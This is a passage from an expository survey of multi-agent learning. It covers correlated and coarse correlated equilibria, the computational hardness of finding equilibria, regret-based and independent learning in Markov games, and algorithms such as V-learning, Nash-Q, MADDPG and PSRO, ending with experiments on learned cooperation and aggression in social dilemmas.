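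Σ p(a_i, a_−i) [ u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a_−i. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the recommendations are independent. Correlation cannot help in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because defecting pays more whatever the signal recommends.

Not every such signal helps in chicken, either. Suppose the signal never tells both drivers to give way and instead tells both to go, again with probability 1/3. A driver told to go now faces an even chance that the other was too, so both choices have an expected payoff of 2 and obeying is still a best response. Under this signal, each driver's expected payoff is only 5/3, lower than in any symmetric Nash equilibrium, and they crash a third of the time.

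A correlated equilibrium does not require an actual mediator. Aumann proved that if players start from the same prior beliefs, and it is common knowledge that each maximises its expected payoff given its information, then their actions follow a correlated equilibrium. They do not need to know each other's policies. The shared prior is a strong assumption, particularly for agents trained separately on different experience.

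People seem willing to follow such signals. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, report that the vast majority of participants in laboratory experiments followed a mediator's recommendations, although it was hard to tell why. They also describe a 1998 experiment by Moreno and Wooders with a three-player guessing game in which two of the players had identical interests. The players could send each other messages before choosing, and the results fitted a form of correlated equilibrium but clearly not Nash equilibrium.

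In games with several steps, the timing of the signal matters. In an example from Forges and Ray, player 1 can stop the game, which gives both players 3, or continue to a second stage. There, both players choose at once between two ways of coordinating, with payoffs of (7, 2) and (2, 7), and they get nothing if they fail to coordinate. If players receive all their signals before the game starts, player 2 can never expect more than 3, because player 1 will not continue with a plan that gives player 1 at most 2. If a public coin toss between the stages decides how they coordinate, player 1 is willing to continue and both expect 4.5.

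Coarse correlated equilibrium asks for less. Each agent decides whether to commit to the signal before seeing its own recommendation. The condition is that no agent would do better by opting out and playing some fixed action b_i:

Σ p(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ p(a) u_i(b_i, a_−i) for every agent i and action b_i.

With only two actions per player the two concepts coincide, so it takes a larger game to separate them:

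| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Centre | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

The only correlated equilibrium here is (Top, Left), which gives each player 3. Suppose instead that a signal chooses among (Top, Left), (Centre, Middle) and (Bottom, Right) with equal probability. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because committing to the signal gives each player 4 on average, while opting out gives at most 8/3. But a player who received "Bottom" and could still switch would play Top and get 4 instead of 2. Bottom is worse than Top whatever the other player does, yet this equilibrium uses it a third of the time. Coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore a sensible target when agents can bind themselves to a signal, but a doubtful one when they cannot.

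### Leading and guessing

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one agent commits to a policy and the other responds to it. The leader chooses π₁ to maximise U₁(π₁, b(π₁)), where b(π₁) is the follower's best response. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate the value of leading with this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
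| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player a higher payoff than Up, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Down, Left), with payoffs of 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. But if the row player commits to Up, the column player chooses Right, and they get 3 and 2. The row player can do even better by committing to play Up a third of the time and Down otherwise. Left and Right then give the column player the same expected payoff, and if it chooses Right, the row player averages about 3.67. The column player averages only about 0.67, less than in the Nash equilibrium, so commitment does not always benefit both players.

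The leader must know how the follower will respond and make a commitment that the follower can observe. In repeated play, a row player can get the same effect by sticking with Up until the column player adapts. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when several agents adapt. Teaching works less well when everyone tries it. In chicken, the leader presses on and gets 4, but two would-be leaders crash. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, uses two such "bully" agents to illustrate the trouble with multiple teachers.

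Self-confirming equilibrium relaxes a different assumption, that agents are right about what would happen if they acted differently. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, require each agent's policy to be a best response to its beliefs μ_i about the others, but the beliefs need to be correct only about situations that actually occur:

π_i is a best response to μ_i, and μ_i(h) = π_−i(h) for every history h that occurs under π.

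Suppose a shop earns 2 a week and could earn 3 by expanding into a rival's town. The rival would share the market, but the shop expects a price war that would leave it with 0, so it stays out and never learns that it is wrong. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the shop would gain by expanding. Reinforcement learners that stop exploring can get stuck in the same way, as can traders who never test a different price. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) narrows the concept by letting players use what they know about each other's payoffs. If the shop knew that a price war would leave the rival with less than sharing the market would, it could work out that the rival would not start one.

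### Judging the outcome instead

Equilibrium concepts are about whether agents would want to change their policies. Other standards depend only on the agents' returns. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other feasible outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Total welfare is the sum of returns. Albrecht and colleagues use the product of returns as a simple measure of fairness because, for a given total, the product is highest when all returns are equal.

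| Outcome in chicken | Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 always goes first | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Alternating traffic light | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Private signal, 1/3 each | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 7.11 |
| Both always give way | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The total and product of the drivers' payoffs are highest when both give way, but that is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Having driver 1 always go first is Pareto-efficient, since any change that helps driver 2 makes driver 1 worse off. The traffic light is not Pareto-efficient, because both drivers would prefer that both always give way, yet most people would call the light fairer than having driver 1 always go first. Pareto efficiency is thus a weak standard on its own, and every outcome of a two-player zero-sum game meets it.

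The product breaks down when returns can be negative. Albrecht and colleagues note that it would rate returns of (−0.1, −100, 100) as fairer than (−0.1, 1, 1). The bargaining solution that John Nash proposed in 1950 avoids this by measuring each agent's gain from a disagreement point d, which is what the agents get if they fail to agree. Among the feasible outcomes that leave neither agent worse off than d, it picks the one that maximises

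(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

For the two hot-dog vendors, let the disagreement point be the $300 and $100 they earn when both go to the beach. Splitting up earns them $600 and $80 if vendor 1 has the beach, or $240 and $200 if vendor 2 has it. The Nash solution is to take turns at the beach, for averages of $420 and $140. Their combined $560 is less than the $680 they would share under Kalai and Kalai's coco value, but taking turns requires no payments between them. The solution also stays the same if one vendor's payoffs are measured in different units, so nobody has to compare how much a dollar matters to each vendor. But it depends heavily on the disagreement point, so a vendor who can credibly threaten a worse outcome can shift the deal.

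The price of anarchy connects the two kinds of standard. It is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. Using one-shot Nash equilibria, it is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, 6/4 = 1.5 in chicken and 8/2 = 4 in the stag hunt. The stag hunt has the highest ratio even though its best equilibrium achieves the highest possible welfare, so the loss comes entirely from equilibrium selection. A wider equilibrium concept can raise the ratio but never lower it. With correlated equilibria, chicken's ratio rises to 1.8 because of the signal that causes crashes. The ratio is also meaningful only if the payoffs have a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma cuts it from 3 to about 1.2 without changing anyone's incentives. Traffic researchers use travel times, which have a natural zero, to measure the delay caused by selfish routing,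 including cases where a new road slows everyone down.

### Should learning agents aim for equilibrium?

Shoham and colleagues argue that researchers had adopted equilibrium as a target without asking what it was for. In much of the work they reviewed, researchers let a learning rule play against itself in a two-player game and checked whether play converged to a Nash equilibrium of a single round. Convergence doesn't show whether the agents earn much or how they would do against a different learner. A repeated game also has so many possible policies that players can't be expected to consider them all. Shoham and colleagues cite a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship with 495 entrants, whose winner tried to work out what opponents were thinking. An entrant who played the equilibrium strategy, choosing each move with equal probability, could expect only to break even.

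Standards based on reward can also fail. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed action would have earned it more on average against the actions its co-players actually took. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate get 3 per round, but each would have got 5 by defecting against the same actions, so each has a regret of 2 per round. The no-regret standard therefore rules out steady cooperation, because the regret calculation leaves out how the co-player would have reacted to defection.

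Shoham and colleagues want researchers to state which question they are asking. They distinguish computing solutions, describing how people or animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling a team, and designing an agent that earns a high reward. For the last, they propose that an agent should do nearly as well as possible against a stated class of opponents, earn close to the minimum it can guarantee itself against anyone else, and do well against copies of itself. They still see a role for equilibrium, especially in simple games repeated many times.

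Those who replied accepted much of this. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, agree that there had been a "rush to equilibrium", but they object to the rock-paper-scissors example. A tournament always has a winner, who may just have been lucky in their opponents, so the relevant test is whether the whole population's play resembles an equilibrium. They argue that economists study learning mainly to find out when to expect equilibrium. They therefore see little point in asking which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, since nothing ensures that agents would start with such rules. They also point out that teaching matters less in large populations, because a driver who will probably never meet the same driver again has little reason to teach anyone a lesson.

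Others answered with particular uses in mind. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, notes that direct algorithms often compute equilibria more efficiently than learning does, so learning is most useful when the rules of the game are unknown. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report that surprisingly simple models without foresight can predict how people learn in some of these settings. A good description of behaviour may therefore not require an equilibrium.

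Stone thinks the critique does not go far enough, because it still treats every problem as a game to be solved. In simulated robot soccer, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes a decision ten times a second with incomplete information. One can write this down as a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium with the methods of 2007. Since then, as Yang and colleagues describe, game-theoretic learning methods have beaten top human players at Go and two-player poker and reached expert level at Stratego. The size of a game is now a weaker objection, but those are all two-player zero-sum games. In a mixed-interest game such as driving, two drivers can each compute an equilibrium policy perfectly and still crash if they have computed different equilibria.

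## Can learning agents reach these equilibria?

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one. Learning agents have a harder task because each usually observes only its own rewards. Simple learning rules can still reach some kinds of equilibrium, but other kinds probably take too long to compute in large games, even for a program given every payoff.

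### Why Nash equilibria are hard to compute

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time). Efficient algorithms can find a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. No efficient algorithm is known for general-sum games, and the main reason to doubt that one exists is that the problem is PPAD-complete.

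The standard PPAD problem concerns a huge network of one-way links in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. A short program computes any node's neighbours. Given a node with a link out and none in, the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. One must exist, because the network is finite and the path from the given node cannot loop back on itself. But if each node has a 100-bit label, following the path could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

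PPAD contains every search problem that translates efficiently into this one. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if all the others translate into it, so an efficient algorithm for one complete problem would solve them all. (The better-known notion of NP-completeness does not fit here, because it applies to questions of whether a solution exists, and an equilibrium always exists.)

Finding a Nash equilibrium is in PPAD because Nash's proof reduces it to finding a fixed point of a function, which is a set of policies that the function leaves unchanged. The function shifts each player's policy towards actions that would do better against the other players' policies, so a fixed point is an equilibrium. One can find an approximate fixed point by dividing the space of policies into small cells and following a path from cell to cell until it ends.

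Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the harder direction by building games whose equilibria solve any given fixed-point problem. In these games, a player's probability of choosing action 1 stands for a number. To make player Z's number equal player X's, they add a third player, W, who bets on which of the two will choose action 1. Z gains by choosing action 1 when W bets on X, and action 0 when W bets on Z. If Z's probability were higher than X's, W would bet on Z, and Z would then never choose action 1. If it were lower, W would bet on X, and Z would always choose action 1. Both cases are contradictions, so the two numbers must be equal in equilibrium. Other small groups of players add or multiply, so a large enough game can compute a function and feed the output back in as the input.

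Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) recount in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that this construction started from a network of players who each interact with at most three others, then compressed it into a four-player game. Two independent proofs extended the result to three-player games, and Chen and Deng settled the two-player case in 2006.

Accepting an approximate equilibrium helps only a little. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best efficient method for two players finds policies from which neither can gain more than about 0.31 by switching. In chicken, that standard would accept both drivers giving way, since a driver who switches gains only a quarter of the payoff range. For ten players, the methods the paper lists limit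 each player's possible gain only to about 0.89.

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player takes roughly n^(log n) steps when the allowed error is below some fixed threshold. For 1,000 actions, that is about 10³⁰ steps. Deng and colleagues then showed that the problem is similarly hard for any fixed error below 1 once there are enough players.

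Both results assume that the path-following problem takes nearly exponential time. In 2026, preprints from OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude reported refutations of a similar hypothesis about 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported results do not directly contradict the PPAD assumption, which already allows savings of that size.

### From low regret to coarse correlated equilibrium

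Correlated equilibria of one-shot games are much easier to find. Linear programming finds them efficiently because the unknowns are the probabilities of the joint actions and every condition is a linear inequality. Chicken, for example, has four unknown probabilities and four inequalities.

Agents can also approach a coarse correlated equilibrium by learning, without knowing each other's payoffs. Each agent only needs to keep its regret low. If a^t is the joint action in round t, agent i's regret after T rounds is

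R_i(T) = max over b of Σ_t [ u_i(b, a_−i^t) − u_i(a^t) ].

This is how much more the agent would have earned with the best single action b, if the others had acted as they did. Now let p(a) be the fraction of rounds in which the agents played joint action a. Counting by joint action instead of by round gives

R_i(T)/T = max over b of Σ_a p(a) [ u_i(b, a_−i) − u_i(a) ].

The right-hand side is the most that agent i could gain by opting out of a signal that draws joint actions from p. If every agent's average regret is at most ε, no agent can gain more than ε by opting out, so p is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. The agents need no mediator because responding to the same history correlates their actions.

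For example, suppose two drivers in chicken have taken turns going first. Each has averaged 2.5, but would have averaged only 2 by always giving way or always pressing on against the same actions by the other driver, so both have negative regret. Their record of play matches the alternating traffic light.

Hedge, or multiplicative weights, is a rule that keeps regret low. It picks each action with probability proportional to exp(η × total payoff), where total payoff is what that action would have earned so far and η controls how fast the rule adapts. With payoffs between 0 and 1, A actions and a suitable η, regret after T rounds is at most √(T ln A / 2), whatever the other agents do. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59, or 0.006 per round.

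Regret can fall faster if all players use a suitable rule, such as an optimistic version of Hedge, which counts the latest payoff a second time as a forecast of the next one. For two-player zero-sum games, *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret that optimistic Hedge matches up to a constant factor when both players have the same number of actions.

Low regret does not guarantee a good outcome. Two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret, since switching to stag alone would earn nothing, yet each gets 1 instead of the 4 they would get by hunting stag together. Low-regret guarantees also apply only to average play, so the current policies may keep changing. In a three-action game that Shapley published in 1964, players cycle forever when each best-responds to the other's average past play, and they stay with each pair of actions for longer and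 longer. While cycling, they earn a combined 1 per round, more than the combined 2/3 in the Nash equilibrium.

Swap regret, a stricter standard, measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. If all agents have low swap regret, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell published a simple rule in 2000 that achieves this by having agents switch between actions with probabilities proportional to these regrets.

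A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's updates do not depend on the others' payoffs. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell also proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule based only on current policies leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Randomised rules with some memory can reach equilibrium, but they work roughly by trial and error and may take extremely long. According to Deng and colleagues, Babichenko and Rubinstein later showed that no method is fast in every game when each player knows only its own payoffs. The information the players must exchange may grow exponentially with their number, even if they only need policies that are nearly optimal for most of them.

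### Why Markov games are harder

If a Markov game lasts a fixed number of steps, a planner can find an equilibrium by working backwards. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, so linear programming gives a coarse correlated equilibrium and each agent's value in that state. Adding those values to the rewards one step earlier gives another set of one-shot games to solve, and so on back to the start. The resulting policy depends on the state and the number of steps left.

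This also works approximately for a discounted game with no last step. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after about 46 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight, so the planner can cut the game off there.

But a modeller might want a stationary policy, which acts the same way every time the agents return to a state. There is then no last step to start from, and the value of a state depends on the policy in later states, which may lead back to it. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players and a fixed discount factor. Their proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state. With no simultaneous actions to correlate, a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is effectively a Nash equilibrium and just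 as hard to find.

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that computing a coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete when one player controls every transition and both affect the rewards, if the shared signal may depend only on the current state. The difficulty therefore doesn't come only from players taking turns to control the game. In these games, low-regret learning can still efficiently produce a coarse correlated equilibrium if the agents draw a shared random seed at the start and use it throughout.

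Both papers relied on a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD to show that equilibria are hard to approximate to within a fixed error when they need to hold only on average over starting states. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI preprint that reports a proof of the conjecture.

### V-learning

Working backwards requires a known model. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, show how agents can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in an unknown game with a fixed number of steps, H. Each agent keeps an estimate V_h(s) of its return from state s at step h, and runs a separate low-regret algorithm for each state and step. On the t-th visit, it does the following:

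1. It picks an action using that state's low-regret algorithm, then observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It updates its value estimate: V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t [ r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ], capped at the highest possible return.
3. It passes r + V_{h+1}(s′) to the low-regret algorithm as the payoff of the chosen action.

The learning rate α_t is (H + 1)/(H + t), so with H = 10 steps it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. The bonus β_t encourages exploration by raising the value of rarely visited states, and it shrinks with more visits.

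V-learning agents don't need to estimate the value of joint actions. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, a table of joint actions has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 entries for each state and step, while the agents' policies involve only 50 action probabilities. Ignoring constants and logarithms, V-learning finds an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes and an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA²/ε², where H is the number of steps per episode, S is the number of states and A is the size of the largest single action set.

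Suppose there are 100 states and 10 steps, and the agents accept an error of 1 out of a maximum return of 10. The formula gives 50 million episodes. The best earlier method, which learned centrally, had a bound of about 10¹⁵. Any method needs at least about H³SA/ε², or 500,000, episodes, so a hundredfold improvement may still be possible.

The agents can train without communicating, but they need a shared random seed to play the policy they learn. Each run of that policy starts from a randomly chosen training episode. At every step, the agents use the seed to pick the same earlier visit to the current state, and each plays the policy it had then. They must therefore store their past policies, and their actions depend on the history as well as the state. The algorithm of Daskalakis and colleagues also runs in polynomial time and produces a policy that depends only on the state and the step,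 but its agents need shared randomness during training too.

### What fully independent learners can achieve

V-learning doesn't guarantee how well the agents do while they are learning. If agents learn and act with no shared seed, T episodes produce a mixture of T sets of independent policies. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium of this form is PPAD-hard, so no efficient rule can give all independent learners low regret in every Markov game. V-learning avoids this hardness result because it chooses again from its past policies at each step, which creates far more combinations than there were training episodes.

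Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give a method that works without any sharing, but its error after T episodes shrinks only as T^(−3/(3H+1)), where H is the number of steps per episode. With ten steps, halving the error takes about 1,300 times as many episodes, while V-learning needs four times as many. In discounted games the method runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. They also prove that no polynomial-time method exists if path-following in PPAD takes nearly exponential time.

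Convergence is much faster if agents know their expected payoffs exactly, though traders and drivers rarely do. In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025), each agent can query the average reward and next state for any of its actions, given the others' current policies. When all agents use the same optimistic rule, the error after T rounds is on the order of (log A)² log T / T, the best known rate.

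In a stronger kind of correlated equilibrium, each agent can see its whole recommended policy before play begins. A plan made by working backwards can then fail, because an agent may learn that the plan will favour its partner later and leave the game early. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, solve this by requiring every recommended action in a state to give the agent roughly the same expected payoff, so that seeing the plan early gives the agent no useful information. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε when the number of players is fixed, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of players.

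However, finding an approximate correlated equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in games where each player chooses from a continuous, many-dimensional set of strategies. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*.

### Markov potential games

In some games, even fully independent learners reach a Nash equilibrium. A Markov potential game has a single function Φ, the potential, that captures every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy, its return and the potential change by the same amount:

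V_i(s; π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(s; π_i, π_−i) = Φ(s; π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(s; π_i, π_−i)

for every agent i, state s and pair of policies π_i and π_i′. A game with identical rewards is the simplest case, with the shared return as the potential. The three two-action games from the first section are also potential games:

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
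| One cooperates, the other defects | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both defect | 3 | 0 | 1 |

For example, a player who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 2, and the potential rises from 0 to 2.

An agent that follows the gradient of its own return also follows the gradient of Φ. All the agents are therefore increasing the same function, so with small enough steps they cannot cycle. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that independent policy gradients converge to an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. The proof also uses the single-agent result that, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, an agent that cannot improve by following its gradient already has a best response.

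A high potential does not necessarily mean high welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma the potential is highest when both players defect, so they are guaranteed to converge, but to a bad outcome. In the stag hunt it has two equally high peaks, and which one the hunters reach depends on their starting policies. In chicken, two drivers who start with the same policy and make identical updates converge to giving way half the time, with a payoff of 2 each. Any small difference between them would eventually push them towards an equilibrium in which one always goes first.

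It can also be hard to tell whether a Markov game has a potential. Leonardos and colleagues show that some Markov potential games include states where the immediate game is zero-sum. Conversely, a Markov game can have a potential in every state taken separately but none overall, because an agent's action also affects which state the others face next.

### Q-learning with an equilibrium in each state

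An older family of algorithms extends Q-learning by estimating the value of joint actions. In Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman introduced in 1998, agent i makes the update

Q_i(s, a₁, …, a_N) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a₁, …, a_N) + α [ r_i + γ Nash_i(s′) ].

Here Nash_i(s′) is agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game whose payoffs are all agents' Q-values in the next state s′. Each agent keeps a copy of every agent's Q-table, so it must observe everyone's actions and rewards. It must also compute a Nash equilibrium at every update, which can be hard.

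The convergence proof requires each of these one-shot games to have one of two kinds of equilibrium. Either every agent gets its highest possible payoff, as when both hunters choose stag, or no agent would be worse off if the others deviated, as when both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Chicken has neither kind. If the two drivers' programs pick different equilibria, each learns values for a plan the other isn't following.

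Littman's Friend-or-Foe Q-learning (2001) avoids both the equilibrium problem and the need to observe others' rewards. The designer labels each co-player a friend or a foe, and the agent assumes that friends will act to maximise its return and foes will act to minimise it. The values always converge, but these assumptions may be wrong.

Correlated-Q, which Greenwald and Hall introduced in 2003, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated one, which linear programming can find. A selection rule, such as the highest total payoff or the best outcome for the worst-off agent, makes everyone pick the same kind of equilibrium. Agents still need each other's rewards, and they need a shared signal to carry out the result. The table gives each player's payoff if both use the same method in a one-shot game:

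| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the other as a friend | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Treat the other as a foe | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Correlated equilibrium with the highest total | 1 | 2.67 | 4 |

In chicken, two "friends" crash because each presses on, expecting the other to give way. Two "foes" both give way, which is not an equilibrium.

Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed in 2005 that a method that derives its policy from Q-values alone can miss the equilibrium, even if the values are exact. They constructed small turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium requires an agent to randomise. An agent is willing to randomise only between actions with equal Q-values, and equal values do not determine the probabilities it should use. In these games, value-based methods repeatedly cycle through the same policies.

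### Critics that see every action

These Q-learning methods need a table entry for every joint action, so they cannot handle many agents or continuous actions such as steering. MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses neural networks instead. Each agent has an actor, μ_i, which chooses an action from the agent's own observation o_i. It also has a critic, Q_i, which estimates the agent's return from the full state information x and all the agents' actions. The actor's parameters θ_i move in the direction

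∇J_i = E[ ∇_{θ_i} μ_i(o_i) ∇_{a_i} Q_i(x, a₁, …, a_N) ], evaluated at a_i = μ_i(o_i).

The critic estimates how a small change in the agent's action would affect the agent's return, and the actor adjusts its policy accordingly. Each critic trains on its own agent's reward, so the method also applies to mixed-interest games. Giving the critic every agent's action reduces non-stationarity, because the immediate reward and next state depend on the joint action in the same way even when the agents' policies change. The estimated future return still depends on those policies, so the critic must keep learning.

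The critics need every agent's observations and actions during training. A designer can provide these in a simulator, but rival firms are unlikely to share them. After training, each actor uses only its own observations.

A better critic leaves the agent's objective unchanged, so in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an accurate critic still assigns a higher value to defecting. MADDPG also doesn't guarantee convergence. In 2020, Mazumdar and colleagues constructed general-sum games with simple linear dynamics and quadratic costs in which policy gradients move away from the Nash equilibrium even when they start close to it. Agents can become too specialised to their training partners, too. Lowe and colleagues tried to reduce this by training several policies for each agent and choosing one at random for each episode.

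### Growing a population of policies

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, train agents against a growing population of policies. The method repeats four steps:

1. Start with one or more policies for each agent.
2. Simulate every combination of policies and record the average returns in a payoff table, which researchers call an empirical game.
3. Solve this game for a distribution over policies, for example a Nash equilibrium.
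4. Use reinforcement learning to train a best response for each agent against the others' distribution, add it to the population, and return to step 2.

The process stops when no new policy earns more than the existing ones. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with only rock adds paper and then scissors, and the solution becomes an equal mix of all three. With exact best responses and a finite set of policies, the process reaches an equilibrium of the full game, though in the worst case it must first add almost every policy. If the reinforcement learner misses a better response, the process may stop before reaching an equilibrium.

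In mixed-interest games, the starting population can determine the outcome. If two hunters start with a policy of hunting hare, the best response is also to hunt hare, so PSRO stops at once and never adds stag. If two drivers start with a policy of giving way, the best response is to press on, so PSRO adds that policy for each driver and the empirical game becomes the full game of chicken. PSRO has then found every relevant policy, but the solver in step 3 still has to select one of the three Nash equilibria.

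Marris and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with JPSRO, a version that uses correlated or coarse correlated equilibria in step 3. They proved that it converges to the corresponding type of equilibrium in general-sum games with any number of players. The solver can select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but only among those made up of policies already in the population. The table also grows quickly with the number of agents. With 10 agents and 5 policies each, it has 9,765,625 combinations to simulate, although only 1,001 of them differ if the agents are interchangeable.

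## What do self-interested learners do in social dilemmas?

In an early study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learning agents against tit-for-tat, a fixed policy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last action. Every learner found the best reply. Pairs of learners had more trouble, because each faced a partner that kept changing and neither started with a policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents did best if they saw a longer history of play, explored for longer and stored their estimates in tables instead of recurrent neural networks. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds always ended in mutual defection, as Waltman and Kaymak (2006) recount in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning*.

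The payoffs explain this drift. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. An agent that cooperates with probability x therefore expects

J = 3qx + (1 + 4q)(1 − x), which gives dJ/dx = −(1 + q).

The slope is negative for every q, so a policy-gradient learner keeps lowering x. The slope is steepest against a partner that always cooperates. If two learners shared the same x and moved together, each would earn 1 + 3x − x², which increases as x goes from 0 to 1. But each learner's gradient includes only the effect of changing its own x.

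Q-learners without memory can end up cooperating. Waltman and Kaymak analysed agents that replace each estimate with the latest payoff and explore by the Boltzmann rule, which tries an action less often the lower its estimated payoff. In the limit of very rare exploration, two such agents settle on cooperation if R − P > 2(P − S) and on defection if R − P < 2(P − S).

To leave mutual defection, both agents must try cooperating in the same round, and each expects to lose P − S by trying. Mutual cooperation ends if just one agent tries defecting. That agent last received P for defecting, when both defected, so it expects to lose R − P. If this expected loss is large enough, lone defections are rarer than joint attempts to cooperate. With the payoffs above, both sides of the condition equal 2, and the pair cooperates about a third of the time.

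Waltman and Kaymak then ran 50 pairs for 500,000 rounds at each of several learning rates. With S = 0, P = 1, R = 9 and T = 10, at least 48 pairs were cooperating at the end, whatever the learning rate. With P = 3 and R = 6, none were. They also tried a rule that explores at random, ignoring the estimates. With the first set of payoffs, it led 48 pairs to cooperate at a learning rate of 0.05 but none at a learning rate of 1. An experiment with a single setting is therefore weak evidence about Q-learning in general.

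### Gathering and Wolfpack

In a game defined by a payoff table, defecting takes no skill because an agent only has to pick an action. Leibo and colleagues built two grid games in which agents had to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. Two agents played for 1,000 steps per episode, and each trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values instead of storing them in a table.

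In Gathering, each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a delay. Players can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other player leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often agents fired.

After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time. If apples were plentiful and removals short, they were much less aggressive. To classify the game, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful policies from the plentiful settings with aggressive ones from the harsh settings. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets any.

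In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture or the set distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Pairing policies learned in different settings produced examples of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt.

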